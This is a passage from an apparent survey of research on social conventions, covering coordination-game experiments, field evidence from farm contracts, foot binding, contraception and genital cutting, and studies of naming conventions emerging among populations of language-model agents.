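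With P at 3, the same mistake has no lasting effect. The people at 20 and 2 earn 4 from blue and 3 from red, so both go back to blue. The cascade happens only if P is below 2. Counting errors for two groups that mix freely gives the same threshold. If the groups are equal in size, a common norm prevails in the long run when the bonus is less than half the value of matching everyone, which is 4 here.

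Of the six groups in the first study, the three with a bonus of 1 each settled quickly on one colour and kept it until the end. In the three with a bonus of 3, people kept choosing their own favourites for all 150 rounds. A best-response model without errors predicts that people will stick to their favourites in both cases.

Across both of their studies, 96 per cent of choices were best responses. Mäs and Helbing estimated a precision λ of 1.5 per unit of payoff, which gives these chances of an error:

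| State of the group | Bonus of 1 | Bonus of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses their own favourite | 18% | 1.1% |
| One colour, for people who like it | 0.06% | under 0.01% |
| One colour, for people who prefer the other | 1.1% | 18% |

With a bonus of 1, a group of 20 should therefore make three or four errors per round while it is divided, but only about one every nine rounds after it agrees. That explains why the change did not take long. The bonus affected both how often people made errors and whether those errors could spread.

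In the second study, each of seven groups had a ring in which all four of a person's neighbours had the opposite favourite. If everyone starts with their own favourite, nobody matches. Everyone's best response is then to switch, which still leaves nobody matching. People who always made best responses would alternate for ever, as in the reversed corridor game. With a bonus of 1, even a model with logit errors predicts that they will still be alternating after 150 rounds.

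All three groups with a bonus of 1 instead agreed quickly on one colour. The four groups with a bonus of 3 alternated only briefly and agreed sooner than the model predicted, although one later split into blocks. Mäs and Helbing think participants noticed the alternation and stopped assuming that their neighbours would repeat their last choice. A person who expects the neighbours to switch does better by not switching, which is how Nax and Newton's level-2 players reason. Adding random errors improves a rule's predictions only when the rule is already roughly right.

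### What kind of errors people make

The 96 per cent figure is weaker evidence for best response than it seems, because once a group has agreed, people who make best responses, copy their neighbours or act from habit all choose the same colour. Mäs and Helbing also withheld the information that people would need to follow other rules, such as imitating whoever earned the most. The errors are more informative than the 96 per cent figure about how people choose.

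Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, examined the errors from the same experiments. People made errors less often when an error would reduce their payoff more, as the logit rule predicts. The frequency of errors also varied with the payoffs people had already received, which suggested trial and error. Some people made more errors than others. Errors showed little sign of clustering in time or among neighbours.

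Lim and Neary got different results with the Language Game, Neary's model in which two groups prefer different actions. They ran 12 sessions in Hong Kong, each with 20 people and 200 rounds. More than 92 per cent of choices were best responses to the previous round, and most of the errors seem to have had a purpose.

In the sessions with groups of 11 and 9, when the larger group's favourite was the best response, members of the larger group deviated 2 per cent of the time and members of the smaller group 21 per cent. When the smaller group's favourite was the best response, members of the smaller group deviated 9 per cent of the time and members of the larger group 16 per cent. A person who had just deviated did so again in the next round about half the time, compared with 3 or 4 per cent for someone who had just played a best response. Some participants said afterwards that they had deviated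 to show they were unhappy with the current state.

The two experiments gave people different information, which may explain why persistent deviations appeared in only one of them. Lim and Neary's participants knew both groups' payoffs and saw how many people had chosen each action, so others could see when someone deviated in protest. Participants in the ring experiments saw only four neighbours and did not know what those neighbours wanted.

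Lim and Neary's results also count against the logit rule, under which only the difference between two payoffs matters. The chance of a deviation depended on the payoff from the best response but not on the payoff from the deviation. This looks more like Bilancini and Boncinelli's agents, who make more errors when they are doing badly. Lim and Neary's data were better for telling these rules apart, because each group in their games faced 40 possible payoffs, whereas half of the treatments that Mäs and Nax analysed had only six.

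The groups moved between basins of attraction at least five times in every session, and 27 times in one. In the game with groups of 11 and 9, all four sessions began close to the split, in which each group plays its own favourite, and all four left it. Everyone at the split is already playing their favourite, so deviations in favour of one's own group cannot explain this, and some people must have given way. They had good reason to, because both groups earned more under either common norm than at the split. A deviation that lowers a person's current payoff can therefore be a concession as well as a protest, and models that treat deviations as mistakes leave out both.

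Deviations also became less frequent as the sessions went on. If that continued, a population could get stuck in whatever convention it had at the time. The theory of stochastic stability assumes that the chance of an error stays constant, so it would not describe such a population.

The kind of error people make also affects how they divide things. In *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, Hwang, Lim and colleagues derived the long-run norm that each kind produces. Suppose a landlord could get up to 12 from a contract and a tenant up to 6, and each unit the landlord gives up is worth half a unit to the tenant. Earlier theories assumed that the chance of an error did not depend on how much the person lost by making it. They favoured the solutions of Nash or of Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, both of which give the landlord 6 and the tenant 3. If errors follow the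 logit rule and people also lean towards contracts that favour them, the long-run norm is the egalitarian solution, which gives each of them 4. The researchers' experiments suggested that people's errors have both features. Equal division could therefore emerge even though nobody in the model cares about fairness.

### Payoffs that people cannot take in exactly

The error models so far assume that people know what each action is worth and sometimes fail to choose the better one. Frydman and Nunnari (2021), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, argue that much of the randomness arises earlier, while people are working out the values. In their game, two players decide whether to invest. An investor gets 63 points if the other player also invests and 47 otherwise. A player who doesn't invest gets θ points, a number that changes between rounds and that both players see on the screen. If θ is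 between 47 and 63, both investing and neither investing are equilibria. Investing is risk-dominant when θ is below 55.

The 300 participants played 300 rounds each, with changing partners and no feedback. For half of the participants, θ varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20 points. For the other half, it stayed close to 55, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. Research on perception suggests that people better distinguish values they see often, so Frydman and Nunnari expected the second group to react more sharply to small changes in θ.

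They compared the two halves on rounds with θ between 47 and 63. Each extra point of θ lowered the chance of investing by about 4 percentage points among people used to wide variation and about 6 among people used to narrow variation. Partners made the same choice 60.5 per cent of the time in the first half and 63.8 per cent in the second. A quantal response equilibrium with a fixed λ can't explain these differences, since both halves faced the same payoffs in these rounds. Precision, which most of the models treat as a personal trait, seems to depend partly on the situations a person is used to.

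Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels had earlier attributed such randomness to uncertainty about what other people will do. To separate the two explanations, Frydman and Nunnari removed that uncertainty by asking another 100 people to play against a program that they knew would invest only when θ was below 55. These participants still departed from the same rule in 15.3 per cent of their choices, compared with 31.8 per cent when the opponent was human. Frydman and Nunnari concluded that imprecise valuation causes about half of the noise. It may cause more than half, because they counted every departure from a cutoff of 55 as noise, including choices that aren't mistakes, such as those of someone who always invests up to 58 and expects others to do the same.

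### Caution and pessimism

The theorems on risk attitudes imply that cautious people should favour the maximin convention, and the investment game provides a rough check. A maximin player stops investing when θ passes 47. A risk-neutral player who thinks the partner is equally likely to invest or not stops at 55, and a player who trusts everyone to aim for the best joint outcome stops at 63. The average estimated cutoff was 57.2 points for participants used to narrow variation and 58.5 for the others. Both averages are above 55, so participants were slightly hopeful overall, mainly because a few people nearly always invested.

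This provides little evidence about risk aversion, because such a game can hardly detect it. A player who valued points at their square roots would stop investing at 54.7 instead of 55. Even one who counted losses below 55 points double would stop at 53. Differences in what players expect of their partners could easily hide effects this small.

Caution and pessimism are also hard to distinguish by choices alone. In the A/B game, a risk-neutral person who tends the plot must expect more than 57 per cent of partners to do the same, while a square-root villager needs to expect only 29 per cent. An experimenter who sees someone tend the plot can't tell which type they are without also measuring beliefs or risk attitudes. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels measured risk attitudes separately in 2009 and found that behaviour in coordination games was related to risk aversion.

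People's first choices in coordination games tend to be optimistic. *Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking* (Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri, 2009) analysed first choices in games run by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil. Among the models that combined an equilibrium with noise, those using the payoff-dominant equilibrium fitted better than those using the risk-dominant one or maximin. But Lim and Neary recount that in games where everyone's pay depended on the lowest effort in the group, groups above a certain size consistently ended up at the worse, risk-dominant equilibrium.

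Group size can explain the decline without a growing aversion to risk. If each person independently makes a high effort with a probability of 90 per cent, a single partner will do so 90 per cent of the time, but 14 partners will all do so only 23 per cent of the time. High effort can therefore be a bad choice in a large group, and people learn this after a few rounds.

### Overturning a convention

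In 2018 Centola, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Baronchelli adapted the naming task to study how conventions change. Ten groups of roughly 20 to 30 people first settled on a name. A minority working for the experimenters then insisted on a new one, whatever their partners did. The group switched to the new name when the minority made up about a quarter of the group or more, but not when it was smaller.

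This is much less than the half that one might expect in a game where all names are equally good. The difference can come from people's limited memories. Suppose everyone outside the minority uses whichever name came up more often in their last few encounters. A 25 per cent minority will sometimes make up most of a person's recent partners by chance. That person then adopts the new name, which makes others more likely to meet it. If f(x) is the chance that most of the remembered partners used the new name when a share x of the population uses it, a committed minority c leads to a fixed point when

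x = c + (1 − c) f(x)

If c is small, one solution has most people still using the old name. Above a critical value of c, that solution disappears, and the whole group moves to the new name.

| Encounters remembered | Critical minority |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 11 | 24% |

The critical minority approaches one half as people remember more encounters. A quarter is plausible for people who remember about a dozen, but there is no reason to expect the same figure for every norm. It would also change if the new convention were more or less rewarding than the old one. The minority in the experiment was also unusually stubborn, because its members had no reason to care about failing to match. Real campaigners are worse off when they fail to match, and some give up.

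In 2021, James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler studied how norms change when nobody has been planted to campaign for a new one. Their participants' preferences shifted gradually until a different norm would have been better for the group, but anyone who moved early lost money by failing to conform. In 96 per cent of cases, a threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the old norm. Many groups kept a norm that had become harmful. This happened even when groups could set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, because they set it too high. The people who started a change tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more. If a few unusually bold people have to go first, a group's average risk aversion could therefore predict poorly whether its norm will change.

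### From an hour to a generation

These experiments lasted up to 300 rounds, usually in a single sitting. That is short for a greeting custom, which people may use several times a day, but a landlord and a tenant who renew a contract once a year would take three centuries to complete as many rounds. The low stakes, the lack of lasting relationships and the fixed membership of the groups therefore seem to be more serious obstacles than the number of rounds to applying the results to norms that last for generations.

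In the ring experiments, each unit was worth 2 Swiss francs, but the researchers paid for only three of the 150 rounds. An error that lost one unit therefore reduced a person's expected earnings by about 4 centimes. According to the fitted rule, people made such errors about 18 per cent of the time. It would be unwise to use the same λ for a family deciding whether to break a marriage custom, where a mistake could leave a daughter without prospects. Errors there are presumably much rarer, which would make the norm last longer. But the people who deviate may also be more determined, which would make the norm easier to overturn.

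The participants were also strangers who would not meet again, so nobody could shun a deviant after the session. The experiments are therefore more informative about conventions that people follow to match one another than about norms that depend on disapproval.

To last for generations, a norm also has to survive the replacement of everyone who follows it. Mohan and Biro (2026), in *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, studied this on a small scale. Pairs of people played a colour-matching game first used with baboons and developed arbitrary colour rankings that determined their choices. The researchers then paired experienced players with newcomers. The new pairs formed a convention faster than the original pairs had, but it was not the one the experienced player already knew.

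A newcomer to a pair makes up half the population, so this is a severe test. A young person in a village meets many people who already follow the custom and has little influence on any of them. An experiment that replaced one member of a large group at a time would be closer to how norms pass between generations.

*Evolution of language*, a study of naming from eBay's Big Data Lab, argues that small laboratory studies help to develop theories but are difficult to generalise from. That seems right for quantities such as the size of a critical minority or the time a group takes to agree, which depend on the memory, stakes and contacts that the experimenter chose. Generalising is less of a problem for claims about what is possible. A group of 96 strangers agreed on a name without a leader or any reward for general agreement, so a hidden authority is not needed to explain a convention that nobody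 planned. Historical and field evidence is needed to establish whether a particular custom arose that way.

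## Field evidence from contracts, customs and beliefs

Researchers can't restart a society to see whether it would settle on another custom, so they search ordinary records for the patterns a self-enforcing norm should produce. Young expects norms to persist for a long time, change suddenly and differ between communities. He also expects people's choices to vary less than their circumstances do while a norm lasts, an effect he calls compression.

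Retirement in the United States is one of Young's examples. A change in the law in the early 1960s let people retire at any age from 62 to 65 with about the same expected benefits, yet an unusually large number kept retiring at exactly 65 until well into the 1990s. Hedge funds long took 20 per cent of profits whatever their size. The rate goes back to Alfred Winslow Jones, who started the first such fund in the 1940s and said that Phoenician merchants had charged it. These cases are only suggestive, because it is hard to know what people would have chosen without the custom. Farm contracts provide better evidence, since agronomists can measure how good each farm's land is.

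### Sharing the harvest in Illinois

A share contract gives the tenant a fixed fraction of the crop and the landlord the rest. Good land produces more for the same work, so its owner should be able to find a tenant who will accept a smaller fraction. Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, examined 935 share contracts from a 1995 survey of Illinois farms. Over 98 per cent gave the tenant one of three simple fractions of the corn.

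| Region | Tenant gets 1/2 | Tenant gets 3/5 | Tenant gets 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (781 farms) | 94.8% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| South (142 farms) | 14.0% | 31.0% | 53.5% |

Tenants in the north get a smaller share of the crop, as one would expect from the better land there on average. But the best farms within a single county are often nearly twice as productive as the worst, and in Tazewell County, in the north, almost all farms split the crop equally. Farms with the same soil also have different contracts depending on their region. Wages can't explain this, because they are lower in the south, so tenants there should accept smaller shares, even though they get larger ones.

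The simple fractions are weak evidence of a norm by themselves. Each landlord and tenant might round to a convenient number without considering what their neighbours do, but then landlords and tenants on farms with different soil in the same county would often round to different numbers. Equal division is also common outside poor and isolated farming communities. It accounted for about 82 per cent of the Illinois contracts, compared with about 67 per cent in West Bengal in the 1970s.

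Other terms of the contract could offset the uniform shares, and they do partly offset the difference between the regions. Nearly all the tenants who got half the corn paid for half the seed, whereas 95 per cent of those who got three fifths or two thirds paid for all of it. The southern tenants' larger share is therefore worth less than it seems. Seed payments don't explain the uniformity within each region, though, because the terms for seed were about as standard as the shares.

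Burke (2015), in *The Distributional Effects of Contractual Norms*, tested whether the uniformity of contracts affects what people earn, using records from more than 6,000 Illinois farms between 1980 and 1994. After expenses, tenants earned 56 cents more per acre for each extra point on a soil rating that ran from 45 to 100. A ten-point difference was worth about 15 per cent of the median tenant's income per acre, or $2,800 a year on 500 acres. If contracts fully adjusted for soil quality, landlords would get this money.

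The farm records don't support another possible explanation, that better land attracts better tenants who earn the extra income by growing more. A landlord on half shares gets only half of any increase, so to make up for the better soil, the tenant would have to raise yields about twice as fast as the soil alone does. Each soil point adds 1.04 bushels of corn per acre on test plots with standard methods, so the farms would have to gain two or more bushels per point. The farms in the records gained 0.94. Burke also found no clear sign that incomes were riskier on better land, which might have justified paying tenants more. She doesn't conclude that the custom is wasteful, since it spares both sides haggling that could damage their working relationship.

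### The conformity parameter

In Young and Burke's model, a landlord values a contract that gives the tenant a share x at

(1 − x)s + γn

where s is the farm's expected output and n is the number of neighbouring farms with the same contract. The conformity parameter γ is the rent that the landlord would give up to match one more neighbour. Tenants accept any contract that pays at least the local wage. From time to time each landlord renegotiates, choosing by the logit rule. The potential formula then gives the long-run probability of any pattern of contracts, which is proportional to

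e^(λ(r + γc))

where r is the total rent on all farms and c is the number of neighbouring pairs with the same contract.

Young and Burke illustrate this with an imaginary state where tenants can earn 32 elsewhere and contracts set the tenant's share in multiples of 10 per cent. Northern farms produce 85 or 70, and southern farms 70 or 60. If γ is 0, landlords offer tenants 40 per cent on the best land, 50 on the middling land and 60 on the poorest. If γ is 3, matching three neighbours is worth 9, more than the 8.5 that a landlord on the best land would gain by cutting the tenant's share from 50 to 40 per cent. In a simulation of 200 farms with this γ, an equal split became the custom in the north and 60 per cent in the south, with a few pockets of other contracts.

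Raising γ to 8 made each region more uniform but did not merge the two customs. A single custom would have to give tenants at least 60 per cent, because an equal split on the poorest land pays tenants only 30. The hundred northern landlords would together lose 775 in rent by switching to it, and the only gain would come from neighbours matching across the border. With γ at 8, a single custom has the higher potential only if at least 97 pairs of neighbours straddle the border. Regional customs can therefore survive in the long run even when landlords care a great deal about conforming.

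Young and Burke did not estimate γ. The survey recorded each farm's county but not its exact location, and it included few farms that were close together, so they could not tell whether landlords followed their neighbours. To estimate γ, they would have needed to know which contracts the surrounding farms had each time a landlord renegotiated. In the model, a moderate preference for conformity is enough to produce the Illinois pattern, but the strength of that preference among real landlords has not been measured.

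### The end of foot binding

Customs that affect marriage have sometimes ended suddenly. For centuries, many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet so tightly that the girls could never walk far. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) explains the practice as a convention. In Young's summary, families wanted brides with bound feet for their sons, so no family dared to be the only one to stop binding its daughters' feet. After official bans had repeatedly failed, reformers organised societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise mattered as much as the first because it provided husbands for the unbound girls.

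Big Think's *How to Change Society* reports Mackie's example of a rural area south of Beijing, where 99 per cent of women born before 1890 had bound feet and none born after 1919 did. Such a rapid decline fits a tipping point, but a change in everyone's circumstances could also explain it. *Bound Feet, Young Hands* examines whether changes in the work of girls and women in China help to explain foot binding and its end. If binding kept girls at seated handwork such as spinning, families would have had less reason to continue binding once factories made this work unprofitable.

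Comparing villages could help separate the two explanations. If the pledges were decisive, villages with a society should have stopped earlier than similar villages without one. If work was decisive, the timing should have depended on when factory goods arrived.

### Contraception and the identification problem

Members of a group may behave alike because they influence one another, because they face the same circumstances, or because similar people end up in the same group. Working out how much each of these contributes is called the identification problem, and it affects almost every field study of norms. Suppose that half the villages in a district have a good clinic and 60 per cent of women there use contraception, while the other villages have a poor clinic and 40 per cent do. Even if no woman cares what the others do, her neighbours' past choices help to predict hers, because both depend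 on the clinic. Following the villages over time does not solve the problem if the quality of each clinic stays the same.

*Social norms and the fertility transition* (Munshi and Myaux, 2006) reduced this problem by comparing Hindu and Muslim women in the same 70 villages in Bangladesh. Health workers had visited every household once a fortnight since 1978, offering free contraceptives, but use rose only gradually, from 40 per cent of eligible women in 1983 to 63 per cent in 1993. Local religious leaders opposed contraception, and women who used it faced social pressure. The two groups had the same health workers but hardly ever met socially, because young married women rarely left home except to visit relatives and Hindus and Muslims did not intermarry.

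In a village where the share of Muslim women using contraception was 10 percentage points higher, a Muslim woman was about 2.2 points more likely to use it six months later, allowing for her own previous choice. For Hindu women, the figure was 1.6 points. The other religion's share had almost no effect, about 0.1 points for both groups. When Munshi and Myaux divided the women by age or education instead, each group's choices helped predict the other's.

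A good clinic or a new road should affect both religions, so it can't easily produce this pattern, but something that affected only one group in each village could. Munshi and Myaux considered one such explanation, that health workers persuaded only women of their own religion. Among women whose health worker belonged to the other religion, the effect of their own group persisted, at 1.5 points. The effect of the other group was 0.5 points, small but statistically distinguishable from zero, so the separation between the religions was incomplete.

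Even if women in each group do influence one another, the cause need not be a norm. Young points out that women may simply learn from their friends whether contraceptives are safe and useful. He describes a Kenyan study by Hans-Peter Kohler and colleagues that tried to separate learning from pressure by looking at how many of a woman's contacts knew one another. A close-knit circle provides less independent information but can apply more pressure. In areas with little market activity, women in close-knit circles were less likely to use contraception when few of their contacts did, but more likely once about 71 per cent did. This suggests pressure to conform, although women may also have chosen friends who shared their views.

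### Genital cutting in Sudan

Mackie applied his account of foot binding to female genital cutting as well, and development agencies have based programmes on it. The usual model assumes that two families will agree to a marriage only if both cut their daughters or neither does. Cutting costs a family c, and a marriage is worth b. If a share y of families cut, a family gets yb − c on average by cutting and (1 − y)b by not cutting, so cutting is better when

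y > (b + c) / 2b

With b at 10 and c at 2, the border is at 60 per cent. When the cutting rate is above it, families are trapped in a practice that leaves all of them worse off, and a programme that persuades enough of them to stop together should lead the rest to follow. The model also predicts that the cutting rate in any group of families who intermarry will be close to either zero or 100 per cent.

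Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, tested that prediction with about 2,300 girls starting school in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Rather than rely on parents' answers, they had photographers take pictures of the girls' feet. Families there put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. Doctors also asked the girls whether they had been "purified", the local word for cutting. One community had a cutting rate of 100 per cent. The rates in the others were spread between the extremes, with no gap between communities that cut and communities that didn't.

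A community could still contain two separate groups of intermarrying families, each with its own norm. To check this, Efferson and colleagues measured how readily 2,260 adults associated drawings of cut and uncut girls with positive or negative words. Two norms should have produced two clusters of attitude scores, but there was only one. They concluded that cutting families can't be collectively trapped in the way the model describes, although marriage prospects may still matter to some of them. The version published in *Science* in 2015 had the blunter title *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*.

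The all-or-nothing prediction can fail even if every family cares about marriage, provided families differ enough in other ways. Suppose b is 1 and c is spread evenly from −2, for families who value cutting for its own sake, to 3. A family cuts if its c is below 2y − 1, so the only fixed point is a cutting rate of one third. A campaign that adds 0.5 to every family's c would directly reduce the rate by 10 percentage points. That reduction makes it easier for uncut girls to marry, so more families stop and the rate settles at about 17 per cent. Social influence adds to the campaign's effect here without creating a tipping point. The Sudanese results are therefore much stronger evidence against a shared trap than against social influence.

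Later work allows for differences between families. A researcher interviewed in Colby College's *Beyond the Tipping Point* studied data on five generations of women and proposes that every household has its own threshold. One family might stop cutting once half the community has stopped, while another waits for 70 per cent. *Female Genital Mutilation* (2015) compared African countries and found that changes in cutting were strongly related to social expectations and had no clear link to socioeconomic conditions. But people's expectations also depend on what others already do, so this correlation doesn't show which caused which.

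The dispute matters in practice because programmes often ask families to declare publicly that they will stop. According to the University of Zurich, where several of the researchers worked, such a declaration may attract only families who were already inclined to stop and have little effect on the rest. This is an inference from the variety of attitudes in the communities. In an article by Dewedar, Efferson says that the study tested no interventions and so can't show that one works better than another.

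### Estimating a fixed point from surveys

Practices such as cutting and child marriage may also support each other. La Ferrara, Lim and Viviano (2026), in *Estimating Social Norm Complementarities*, model families who choose one practice, the other, both or neither. In their model a norm is an action, and its appeal is

δ + sy + z

where δ is its average value apart from any social pressure, y is the share of people who follow it, s is the strength of conformity and z is the family's private taste. Doing both can be worth more or less than the sum of the parts. A norm's prevalence in equilibrium is a stable fixed point in the same sense as in the A/B game, but here survey data determine the parameters.

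La Ferrara and colleagues used surveys of women in Sierra Leone and Nigeria. They assumed that families respond to the previous birth cohort in their region and ethnic group. To separate one practice from the other, they used laws against child marriage, assuming these laws did not directly affect the appeal of cutting or polygyny.

In Sierra Leone, s was 2.46 for cutting and 0.36 for child marriage, measured in standard deviations of private taste. A 10-percentage-point rise in the cutting rate therefore makes cutting more attractive by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The two practices strongly reinforced each other. This fits local custom, in which cutting is part of initiation into Bondo, a women's society, and marks a girl as ready for marriage. In Nigeria, where families usually cut girls in infancy, the link between the two practices was much weaker. The paper's introduction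 describes it as positive, but the later estimate is −0.09.

For Nigeria, the researchers also studied child marriage together with becoming a second or later wife. Conformity mattered for both practices, but following both brought less social benefit than the sum of the benefits from each alone. This made the practices substitutes, so discouraging one could push some families towards the other. La Ferrara and colleagues suggest that parents who can marry off a daughter young are reluctant to let her become a junior wife, which carries lower status.

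These estimates don't settle whether cutting in Sierra Leone has a tipping point. With a single practice and normally distributed tastes, two stable rates can exist only if s is above about 2.5. The estimate is 2.46 with a standard error of 0.24, so the true value could be above or below that threshold. The link with child marriage makes a tipping point more likely, while differences in schooling and wealth make it less likely because they spread families' inclinations further apart.

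In the researchers' policy simulations, lowering the appeal of cutting by 0.2 standard deviations reduced the share of women with either practice by 20 percentage points after ten years. The same reduction in the appeal of child marriage lowered the share by 6 points. Weakening conformity over cutting by a tenth lowered it by 16 points. If about 80 per cent of girls are cut, this change also lowers the appeal of cutting by about 0.2 standard deviations, so it is about as large as the first.

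The marriage laws help separate one practice from another, but the estimates of s still depend largely on how closely each cohort resembles the one before it in the same region and ethnic group. A local influence that changes slowly, such as the strength of religious teaching, could also make successive cohorts alike, in which case the simulated effects would be too large.

### Zero-sum beliefs and insecurity

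Beliefs are harder to observe than contracts or marriages, and the evidence about zero-sum beliefs comes mainly from surveys. In 2015 Joanna Różycka-Tran, Paweł Boski and Bogdan Wojciszke compared 37 countries and found that people in poorer ones believed more strongly that one person's gain is another's loss. Bergeron, Carvalho and colleagues, whose 2023 model explains how beliefs that discourage effort can spread, found in surveys that people with zero-sum beliefs in the Democratic Republic of Congo were more likely to worry about envy and believe in witchcraft. They also found that people with such beliefs worldwide tended to have lower incomes, less education and less financial security.

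These correlations fit the simulation by Mengesha and colleagues in which cautious populations settle on zero-sum norms, but they fit several other explanations equally well. People in a stagnant economy may believe that gains come at others' expense because there they often do. The belief may also cause poverty by discouraging effort and cooperation. It would be a norm only if people held it because their neighbours do, and neither of these explanations requires that. A design like the one in Bangladesh could test for such influence by checking whether people's beliefs follow those of their own social circle but not those of others in the same local economy.

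Mengesha and colleagues recommend insurance as a way out of zero-sum norms. Researchers could test this directly by offering crop insurance to randomly chosen villages and comparing beliefs there with beliefs elsewhere. Random choice would deal with the identification problem, because the two sets of villages would be alike on average before the insurance began. Researchers could also measure beliefs again after the insurance ended. Beliefs should revert if they had merely followed people's current risks, but persist if the village had moved to a different attractor.

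## Experiments with populations of AI agents

An experimenter can restart a population of AI agents from the same state as often as necessary, which is impossible with a human community. Since 2024, researchers have used this repeatability to study how conventions form among large language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next word from large amounts of text and can follow written instructions.

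Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, adapted the naming task that Baronchelli had earlier run with people. A typical population had 24 agents, all copies of one model. At each step, two randomly selected agents each chose a "name" from the same ten letters. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent's prompt included this rule, the agent's last five interactions (with both players' choices and the points earned), and an instruction to reason step by step. It contained no suggested strategy and no mention of a population, so agents had no reason to aim for general agreement. The researchers shuffled the letters for each prompt so that agents couldn't agree by picking the first one.

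Populations of all four models tested settled on a single letter, three of them within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, in about the same number of rounds, and so did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

### Preferences that single agents lack

Some letters became the norm far more often than others, though each should have done so about equally often if they were equally good. The favoured letters also differed between models. Individual agents' preferences explain part of this. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly started with A, and A always became the norm. But single agents running Llama 2 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant preference among the ten letters in the main experiment, and populations of these agents still favoured some letters.

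A version with only two letters, M and Q, shows how this can happen. With one model, agents repeated their letter 99.4 per cent of the time after a successful first meeting and switched 97.3 per cent of the time after a failed one. Neither habit favours M or Q. The difference appeared in the third meeting. Agents that had failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, chose M next in 84.8 per cent of cases. With the letters swapped throughout that history, agents chose Q in only 45.1 per cent. The two figures would have been the same if agents had treated the letters alike. The preference for M therefore appeared after certain histories, which an agent acquires only by interacting with others. Once M had a small lead, it turned up in more successful meetings and spread.

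In Young's theory, a weak preference that everyone shares can determine which convention lasts. The hidden preference has a similar effect, except that a test of a single agent with an empty memory would not detect it.

After a population had agreed on a letter, the researchers also added agents who always used the losing letter. If there were enough of them, everyone else switched to that letter. Otherwise, the population stayed mixed, because the committed agents never switched. It took a larger committed minority to overturn the letter that tended to win from a fresh start.

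### Recall or interaction

The training data of language models probably includes descriptions of coordination games, and perhaps of the naming experiments themselves. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argued that the agents might be reproducing results from that data. When they gave a model the experiment's prompt, it identified a coordination game, recommended repeating a successful choice and predicted rapid convergence. They also considered it trivial that agents end up agreeing if they keep using a word that has succeeded.

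In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) pointed out that the model's answers were about two players. When they asked several models whether they were facing one opponent or a whole population, every response was one opponent. Repeating the first successful word is a good strategy for a pair, but in a population it could prevent agreement, because different pairs would keep using different words. Knowing that such games end in agreement also doesn't determine which letter an agent should choose. Finally, some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned an established letter for a stronger one without any committed agents, which is hard to explain if the agents were only following a known strategy.

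The reply is convincing against the idea that agents recall a finished result, but less convincing against a weaker objection, that training gives agents both a habit of repeating what works and a shared preference for certain words. If that shared preference were strong enough, agents would agree with hardly any interaction.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a naming game with twelve models small enough for a single consumer graphics card. Six formed a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect one. In the five of these with complete records, the agents all saw the names in the same order, and each of the first 20 interactions matched on the first name in the list. When each agent got its own shuffled list, those five models needed 75 to 129 interactions, so they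 did negotiate somewhat, but they still settled on the same name as before. Simulated agents without a shared preference needed a median of 2,076 interactions.

The list order can't explain the earlier results, because Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled it from the start. But Bin Tareaf also found that rewarding agents for choosing different names did not reverse convention formation, which is harder to reconcile with best responses. Bin Tareaf counts this as a sign of robustness. If it means that agents kept matching even when rewarded for differing, it supports Barrie and Törnberg, at least for these models.

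### When size decides the outcome

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies much larger groups by replacing the running models with a table of their responses. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent has 1,365 possible memory states. The researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word in every state, then simulated agents that chose with those probabilities. They did this for four models and eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his".

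Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that agents had on their own, or create a new one. Llama agents slightly preferred "straight" to "gay" on their own, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Single agents showed almost no preference between "her" and "his" with any of the four models, but groups favoured "her" with two of the models and "his" with the other two.

In nearly every case, the group's preference became stronger as the group grew. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. The size required was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

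Flint and colleagues explain this with a fixed-point equation. Let x_k be the share of agents in memory state k, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j. The population is at a fixed point when

x_k = Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

for every k, so that meetings move as many agents into each state as out of it. Full agreement on either word satisfies the equation. In some cases only agreement on the stronger word is stable. In others both are stable, but the path from empty memories leads into the basin of the stronger one.

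Chance can lead a small group to settle on the weaker word. In a simplified example, agents make their first choices at random, and the weaker word wins only if fewer than 48 per cent of them choose the stronger one.

| Number of agents | Chance that the weaker word wins |
|---|---|
| 24 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.003% |

This differs from stochastic stability, where rare errors select between conventions over very long periods. Here selection happens at the start, because every population begins with empty memories.

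### Whether the result is still a norm

Anagnou and Salge apply their tests for norms to both studies. The convention among 24 agents passes because agents affect one another's scores and different runs end with different letters, but it passes only weakly because of the collective bias. Above the size threshold, repeated runs all end with the same word, so the regularity fails the requirement that similar populations could have settled on something else. Anagnou and Salge classify it as social scaffolding, like the race between high-frequency traders. Here, a preference that the agents acquired in training forces the outcome, and their effects on one another's memories amplify that preference.

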